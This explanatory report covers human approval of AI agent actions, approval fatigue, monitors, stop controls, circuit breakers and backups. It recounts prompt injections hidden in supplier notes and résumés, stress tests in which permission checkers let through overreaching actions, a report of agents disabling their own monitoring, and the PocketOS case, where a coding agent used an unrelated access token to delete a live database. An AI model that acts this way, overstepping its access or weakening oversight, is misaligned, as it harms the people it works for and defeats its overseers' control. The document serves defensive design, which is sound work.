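A request for approval can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice lines into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

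The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests. They divided 80 volunteers into groups of 20, and each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
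| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The fourth version added a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the steps that proved it, but left the person to decide whether this was allowed. It was faster to use than the log, but it is uncertain whether it helped people stop more unsafe requests, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

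A wrong summary could also make matters worse. Hossain and colleagues did not test false summaries and call for a study of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display meant to help find an agent's errors made people more confident, especially when they were mistaken.

The facts in the request should therefore come from records the agent can't alter, not from the agent's own account. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one of the nine scenarios, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% had said they felt confident recognising AI risks. Technical experts were more easily deceived in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to what it produced.

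### Whether people look

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering too many requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. The trial that showed dangerous commands to 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of fatigue. The testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with their own files.

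The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some rejections only mean the user wanted something different, but people evidently do push back when a request is infrequent and concerns the whole job. A company may therefore get more from one approval of a plan than from 40 approvals of single commands. The final payment would still need its own approval, because the agent can depart from the plan.

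Hospitals faced this problem long before AI agents. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many overrides were justified because the alert didn't matter for that patient. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 50 alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

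Even an attentive person may approve a wrong action because of automation bias, which means trusting a machine more than is warranted. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it, as the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%. A person reviewing an agent's payment request receives the same kind of suggestion, that the payment is correct.

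Reducing the number of prompts does not by itself make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

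- People who had to approve all 18 actions allowed 40.3% of the seven unrequested ones.
- A second group received only 10 prompts, because an AI model had cleared the other eight actions. The 10 included all seven unrequested actions, and people allowed 46.1% of them.
- A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time.

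The third group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the first. The experiment can't show why, since the designs differed in several ways and all later recruits went into the third group. Some approvals were also sensible. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but does little harm. Only 20.6% of the first group let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

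A company can't find careless approvals by asking reviewers how sure they are. Dissanayake and colleagues collected confidence ratings for 43 tasks in which programmers had left a hidden defect in place, and 34 of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Visible failures seemed to sharpen attention briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had openly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came between the two. The samples are small, but the results suggest mixing a few harmless test requests with planted errors into the approval queue, which would also measure how often reviewers miss errors.

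### When to ask

Most agents ask for confirmation at the end of a job, if at all. In *When Should Users Check?*, a study presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use commercial agents on five tasks. Across tasks, people checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one, corrected it and waited while the agent redid everything from there.

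The researchers turned this pattern into a model that schedules confirmations. If the person has confirmed step i and the next confirmation comes at step j, the expected time to finish is

time to confirm + P(steps i+1 to j are right) × R(j) + Σₘ P(first error is at step m) × [time to diagnose, correct and redo + R(m − 1)]

where m runs from i+1 to j, and R(x) is the shortest expected time to finish once everything up to step x is right. The software works backwards from the last step and picks the next confirmation that gives the lowest total. The checkpoint formula also balances checking against redoing work, but this model counts a person's time and lets each step have its own error rate.

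One of the study's tasks was an 8-step shopping job in which each step had an assumed 87.5% chance of being right and took 20 seconds to redo. The chance of completing all eight steps without an error is 0.875⁸, or 34%. If step 1 goes wrong and the person checks only at the end, the agent redoes all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. With a confirmation after step 4, it redoes only four, which takes 80 seconds. If step 7 goes wrong, the agent redoes two steps either way, so the earlier confirmation only adds time.

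Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, using a simulated agent that made mistakes at fixed points while shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Intermediate confirmation cut the average time per task by 13.54% compared with confirming at the end, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. It saved about 29% of the time when errors came early and 2% when they came in the middle, but tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate confirmation.

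The experiment measured time and preference, not whether confirmations prevented disasters. The agent's mistakes included failing to replace an out-of-stock item and picking up the wrong ingredient. A confirmation schedule that minimises time will leave a step unchecked if it rarely fails, even if that step transfers $50,000. The researchers suggest mandatory confirmations for high-stakes actions as future work. They also assume in their model that a person who checks a wrong result will recognise it and find the first wrong step, but in 5 of the 40 trials with real agents, people failed to identify an error.

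### A thousand requests a day

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 requests a day, 2 of them harmful, and a person spends 20 seconds reviewing each request. The reviews take about five and a half hours without a break. If the reviewer catches 5% of harmful requests, as the testers did late in their sessions, an average of 1.9 harmful requests get through each day.

Now suppose that fixed rules settle the routine cases and pass on only 30 requests, including both harmful ones. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them takes 10 minutes, and one request in 15 is harmful. If the company instead kept the original five and a half hours of review, each request would get 11 minutes, enough to open the order and call the supplier. If the reviewer then catches 76% of harmful requests, as people did with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, about 0.5 a day get through. That experiment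 used different tasks and far more unsafe requests, so the figure only illustrates the possible gain. Yan's second group shows that the gain may not appear if people answer fewer prompts just as quickly.

The reviewer never sees the requests that the rules let through. If the rules send the reviewer only one of the two harmful requests, even a perfect reviewer misses half. A daily review of 30 random requests from the other 970 would include the missed one about once a month. That would be too late to stop the request, but it would reveal the gap in the rules.

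An AI classifier can also choose which actions a person reviews, or decide on them itself. Anthropic's command checker has two stages. In Anthropic's tests, a fast first filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsidered the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the overall miss rate to 17%. With 1,000 requests a day, the first filter would flag about 85 ordinary ones, which a person could review in about half an hour.

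Replacing the second stage with a person would improve safety only if the person made fewer mistakes. The two miss rates imply that the second stage wrongly clears about 11% of the dangerous actions it receives. People using the best display in the approval experiment cleared 24% of unsafe requests. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the classifier's figures are based on 52 dangerous actions.

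Adding an inattentive person to a good classifier adds very little protection. In the trial with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the person approved, while people stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier decided. However, users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

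Careful approval may still be useful. Anthropic itself says that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to its classifier is "arguably a regression". The disagreement is about how often people can be that careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that speed, complexity and the number of decisions undermine direct review, and notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents carrying out longer sequences of action with less oversight. But Bengio and colleagues find that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, which is a reason to keep people involved.

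### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

Graduated autonomy is a compromise between these positions. A company at first requires approval for most of an agent's actions, then for fewer as the agent builds a good record. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study compared this to how a manager checks a new employee's intermediate work until the employee has done the job correctly several times.

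Their paper suggests a way to update the estimate for each kind of step. The software counts successes (α) and failures (β), and uses α/(α + β) as the chance that the next step is right. With starting counts of α = 9 and β = 1, the estimate is 90%. After 40 correct steps and no failures, it rises to 49/50, or 98%, and fewer steps need confirmation. A failure lowers the estimate and makes confirmations more frequent again.

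An approval record can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful but the reviewer notices only 13.6% of the harmful ones, only about one request in 3,700 will be recorded as harmful. The company would then relax its checks because its reviewers had missed most of the harmful requests. It should base the record on later evidence, such as bank reconciliations and suppliers' complaints, and start a new record when it changes the model or gives the agent a new kind of work.

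How far a company can relax approval requirements also depends on the damage an error could do. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the money is lost. If a clerk earning $30 an hour takes 20 seconds to approve a payment, each approval costs about 17 cents. The expected loss on a $100 payment is 10 cents, so even a perfect reviewer costs more than the errors. On a $50,000 payment the expected loss is $50, so a reviewer who catches only half the errors saves an average of $25 per payment. The company can reasonably stop requiring approval for the small payments once the system has a good record, and keep requiring it for the large ones however good the record is.

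If ten correct payments are enough to end the checks on a supplier, a fraudster can send ten small, genuine invoices before the false one. A change of bank details should therefore always require human approval, whatever the agent's or supplier's record.

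## Detecting and stopping harmful actions in time

A wrong payment that gets past the rules and the reviewer may be the first of many. The company's losses then depend on how fast the agent works and how soon a person or an automated system stops it.

### The time to intervene

The delay between the first harmful action and the last has three parts:

time to intervene = detection + decision + shutdown

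Detection lasts until an alarm goes off. Decision lasts until a person or a program chooses to stop the agent, and shutdown lasts until no further action can take effect. If harm builds up steadily,

damage = rate of harm × time to intervene

Suppose a faulty import corrupts the bank-details file, so the gate approves payments to the wrong accounts. The company's agents send 30 payments a minute, averaging $2,000 each. A monitor alerts a clerk after 60 seconds, the clerk takes 45 seconds to decide to stop the payments, and the payment system takes another 15 seconds to stop. In those two minutes, 60 payments worth $120,000 go out. Even an instant decision by the clerk would save only $45,000 of that.

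Monitoring goes beyond logging by comparing the record with some standard while the agent works and raising an alarm if something is wrong. A company that keeps perfect logs but reads them once a month can take a month to detect a fault. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that people running one AI agent system took between 13 hours and 60 days to notice its past failures. The researchers' automatic monitor runs once a day, which may be fast enough to catch a faulty report but is far too slow for payments.

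Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has done. When the clerk halts the payments after two minutes, the $120,000 is still in the wrong accounts.

### Stop commands that arrive too late

A company can stop an action only before its commit point, which *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines as the point after which the tool can't revoke the action by itself. For a payment, the commit point is the request that captures the money.

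Khan tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five can pause for approval before an action. In all five, if an agent requested two actions in the same step, the framework could hold one for approval while the other went ahead. For example, a clerk might refuse a payment after the email confirming it had already gone out. In some frameworks, actions also took effect after the software had reported them as cancelled or timed out.

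These tests used small programs without an AI model, so they show that the gaps exist but not how often they matter. When Khan ran live models on the frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the gap did not appear.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass through. The gate holds all actions during a pause and refuses any that arrive after a cancellation, and it added about a millisecond to each change. It fails if the agent can act without going through it. For the invoice agent, the stop button should block payments at the gate, because a message telling the agent to stop may not stop a payment already on its way.

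AI agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring over them while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Agents must therefore not have permission to change or disable the stop mechanism or the monitor that triggers it.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of the company's live database to April 24, 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote about 30 hours after the deletion.

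A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. It came across a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at the cloud provider Railway. It needed an access token, a long password that lets software give commands, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.

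The agent then sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's API, the interface through which other software sends it commands, required no confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside the same volume, so the deletion erased both the database and its backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

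Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in an April 27 message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the provider keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups themselves. But the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, and nobody at Railway had been able to confirm that the data could be restored, so Crane spent the weekend rebuilding records that were still recoverable.

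Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also published the agent's written "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated the explanation afterwards, in answer to a question.

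A person watching could not have prevented the deletion. In Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment, people took a median of 16 seconds to judge even a one-line description of an action. Someone who reacted at once still could not have cancelled the request, because Railway's API deleted volumes immediately and permanently.

Several other safeguards could have helped. A token limited to web domains could not have deleted anything. A gate could have held the request for approval, whereas Crane's written rules against destructive commands worked only if the agent followed them. A delay would have been enough by itself, because Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within 10 minutes. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on its website, but not one made through the API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee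 told a customer who had lost a volume on April 13 about this difference. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API only after the PocketOS incident.

A later story is much less certain. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* repeats a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The claim comes from a single Reddit post that is no longer online, and nobody appears to have confirmed it.

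### Measures that buy time

The table applies six arrangements to the corrupted bank-details file, with 30 payments a minute, $2,000 per payment and a two-minute response.

| Arrangement | Wrong payments sent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60 | $120,000 |
| Spending cap of $50,000 an hour | 25 | $50,000 |
| Rate limit of 5 payments a minute | 10 | $20,000 |
| Batches of 10, with a check after each that finds the fault | 10 | $20,000 |
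| Staged release, with the new file used for only 10% of payments at first | 6 | $12,000 |
| Delayed execution, with every payment held for 10 minutes | 0 | $0 |

The rate limit of five payments a minute allows 2,400 payments in eight hours, so it causes little delay on a normal day. At the end of the month, however, paying 600 invoices would take two hours instead of 20 minutes.

These figures assume that detection takes 60 seconds whatever the company does. Often a monitor needs to see a certain number of errors first. If it needs k wrong payments, and payments go out at a rate r, then

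wrong payments = k + r × (decision + shutdown)

With k = 30 and one minute for decision and shutdown, the unlimited system still sends 60 wrong payments. The system limited to five a minute now sends 35, up from 10, because the monitor takes six minutes to detect 30 errors. Slowing an agent down reduces harm only during delays whose length doesn't depend on the agent's own errors, and staged release has the same weakness.

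A delay works only if the monitor can recognise the error while the payments are waiting. A program could do this by comparing the account numbers in the queue with last month's. If the first sign of trouble is a supplier complaining that no money has arrived, a 10-minute delay won't prevent the loss, because the payments will already have gone out.

A rate limit, like a limit on steps, does not prevent a single disastrous action such as the PocketOS deletion. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage cloud software, sets separate limits on tool calls, changes per period, tokens and spending. A company could also limit how many records a single request may delete.

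For deletions, a delay is usually the best of these measures, because few people need a database deleted immediately. Abdelwahab describes how Railway's software responds to a deletion request by scheduling the volume for deletion 48 hours later and leaving the data untouched until then. During that period, a customer can cancel the deletion with a click. The delay is only a reliable safeguard if the agent cannot skip it.

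### Automatic circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that halts an agent when some measurement crosses a threshold, much as an electrical breaker cuts the current in an overloaded wire. It shortens the time to intervene because no person has to decide first. In the payments example, that decision time was worth $45,000.

The circuit breaker in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* trips and hands the case to a person when an agent repeatedly fails to fix the same thing, when the rules repeatedly block its requests, or when a change does not improve the problem that prompted it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds three triggers: an exhausted budget, a high rate of tool errors, and a sudden rise in attempts to exceed the agent's authority.

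Some commercial agents already have simple breakers. Anthropic's Claude Code stops and asks a person to take over after its command checker refuses three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If no one is available, it ends the session. The checker wrongly refuses about 0.4% of ordinary actions, so an agent taking only ordinary actions would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 actions on average. The limit of 20 therefore seldom interrupts a short job but could interrupt a very long one.

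A breaker can act in stages. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that breakers for large groups of agents begin with local measures, such as slowing down the busiest agents, and pause the whole system only if necessary. The payments office could first cut the rate to five payments a minute, then hold all payments above $1,000, then freeze the account. The first step can have a sensitive trigger because a false alarm at that stage does little harm.

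### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. That is about 105 false alarms for each harmful action caught, even though the monitor classifies about 99% of actions correctly.

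| Monitor | True alarms per million actions | False alarms per million actions | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Catches 83%, wrongly flags 0.4% (Anthropic's measured rates) | 83 | 4,000 | 48 |
| Two monitors with the first row's rates, both of which must agree | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 1.1 |

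The second row assumes that one action in 10,000 is harmful and applies the rates Anthropic measured for its command checker. The true frequency could be higher or lower, which would change the ratio. The third row assumes the two monitors' errors are independent, which is often untrue of AI models.

When harm is rare, reducing false alarms improves the ratio of true to false alarms far more than catching the last few harmful actions does. Raising the first monitor's catch rate from 95% to 100% would still leave 100 false alarms for each true one.

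Whether 48 false alarms for every true one are tolerable depends on what each alarm triggers. Freezing all payments 48 times for every real error would soon lead staff to disconnect the monitor. When Anthropic's checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt.

The same monitor can also use different thresholds for different responses. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) used recorded runs of a coding agent to test a monitor that detects agents stuck in loops. At a strict threshold, it caught 11.3% of failed runs with no false alarms, which would suit an automatic reset. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, which would suit an alert to a person. A larger share of alarms would be false at both thresholds on work where failures are rarer.

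### How monitors have performed in use

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, and a second AI agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions within OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

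The sandbox greatly reduces the number of refusals by limiting how many actions go to the reviewer. The reviewer refuses about 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would refuse about 90 of 10,000 actions if it had to check them all, but it checks only 720 and refuses six or seven. The drawback is that the reviewer never sees harm done inside the sandbox.

In artificial tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to offer deterministic guarantees.

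A monitor's miss rate depends heavily on how hard the test is. Anthropic's checker missed 17% of the real cases collected inside the company. The besthub.dev article *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which the same product let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond the user's permission. The testers had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the difference easy to miss. Some of the misses were routine file changes that the product never sends to its checker, but the miss rate was still 70.3% for the kinds of action it does send. An office where an agent handles many similar accounts may resemble the stress test more than Anthropic's sample.

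OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents after they have acted. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system examined tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal failures that both the employees and the monitor missed.

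When a monitor raises no alarms, the system may be healthy or the monitor may be broken. The daily monitor in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* ran on a live system for 12 days without raising an alarm, so the researchers could not calculate what share of its alarms was correct. They had at least tested it beforehand on past incidents and deliberate sabotage.

An accurate, early alarm is useful only if the response to it makes things better. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for AI-controlled robots in 15 combinations of monitor and test setting. By the usual measures of detection and timing, the monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons. But none of the 15 combinations did demonstrably better than never intervening once the downsides of acting on the alarms were included. The robots moved objects in simulations, so the result does not carry over directly to payments. A company should still test the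 alarm together with the response it triggers, and count the good payments delayed as well as the bad ones stopped.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of a slow response to fast harm comes from automated trading. The stockbroker Knight Capital used ordinary software, not an AI agent, but it faced the same timing problem. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

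In late July 2012, Knight installed new code, a few servers at a time, on the system that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On August 1, customers' orders reached that server and activated old code that no longer registered when an order was complete, so the server kept trading. Over 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

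Staged release did not help because no customer orders used the new code until August 1. Before then, each stage could show that the servers still ran, but not that they would handle those orders correctly.

Knight had a warning at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing staff about the fault. It sent 97 emails that named the router and described an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

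When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If they had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, so an automatic block could have stopped nearly all the trading.

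Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, while the router was still trading. Those servers began running the old code as well. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if that version worked correctly. Disconnecting the router from the market first would have been better, but Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system.

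The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 already required some of the controls Knight lacked. Under the rule, brokers must have controls designed to block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, look wrong in price or size, or duplicate earlier orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The passages of the rule quoted in the order do not mention a kill switch, which immediately shuts off a system's access to the market. But the SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally. The law firm WilmerHale highlighted this point for other brokers in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. One disaster can't show how many losses such controls prevent elsewhere, but it does show that displaying a limit on a screen is no substitute for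 automatically blocking orders that exceed it.

### Backups and recovery

How well a company can recover its data depends on the age of its newest good copy, which determines how much work it loses, and on how long that copy takes to restore. If PocketOS had stored a nightly copy elsewhere, it would have lost at most a day's bookings, instead of missing three months of them until Railway found the data.

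A backup is separate only if the same mistake can't destroy both the original and the copy. It should therefore be stored in a different place and protected by a password that the agent can't get, even with its access tokens. PocketOS's own backups didn't meet this standard because they were on the deleted volume, but Railway's copies at another site did.

The company also has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice a fault. The longest such delay recorded in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* was 60 days. If an agent corrupts supplier records and nobody notices for that long, a company that keeps only the last 30 daily backups will find the corrupted records in all of them.

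The only way to know that a backup works is to restore it, because a backup program can report success every night while copying the wrong folder. Staff can load the latest copy onto a separate machine, count the records and compare the payment totals with the bank's ledger. They can also time the restore, since the company needs to know whether it takes one hour or nine before promising customers a recovery time.

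Different backups cover different accidents. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a database command asked Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. A reply called these "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguard applies when someone deletes the whole volume. A 48-hour delay on deleting volumes would not stop an agent from emptying the tables stored on them.

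Restoring data can also cause new harm. If the company restores last night's database at noon, the 200 invoices it paid that morning will look unpaid, and the agent may pay them again. Staff should keep the agent switched off until they have added the morning's payments from the bank's ledger. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites demonstrations in which restoring an agent's earlier state led to a double payment and unauthorised forwarding of email.

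Where a company can't restore an earlier state, a compensating action may still repair the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that developers name the compensating action for each reversible tool in advance. A circuit breaker can then run it without waiting for a person to work out what to do. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that responds to cyberattacks. The agent can take only reversible actions on its own, such as isolating an email, and each one must have a script for reversing it. Because the agent writes these scripts itself, someone should test them on a copy of the system before relying on them.

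A compensating action can also fail if the recipient of a wrong payment has already spent the money. Restoring a backup cannot make a disclosed price list secret again or reverse a dose of medicine. PocketOS apparently got all its data back, but by then its customers had spent a Saturday handing over cars without knowing who had booked them.
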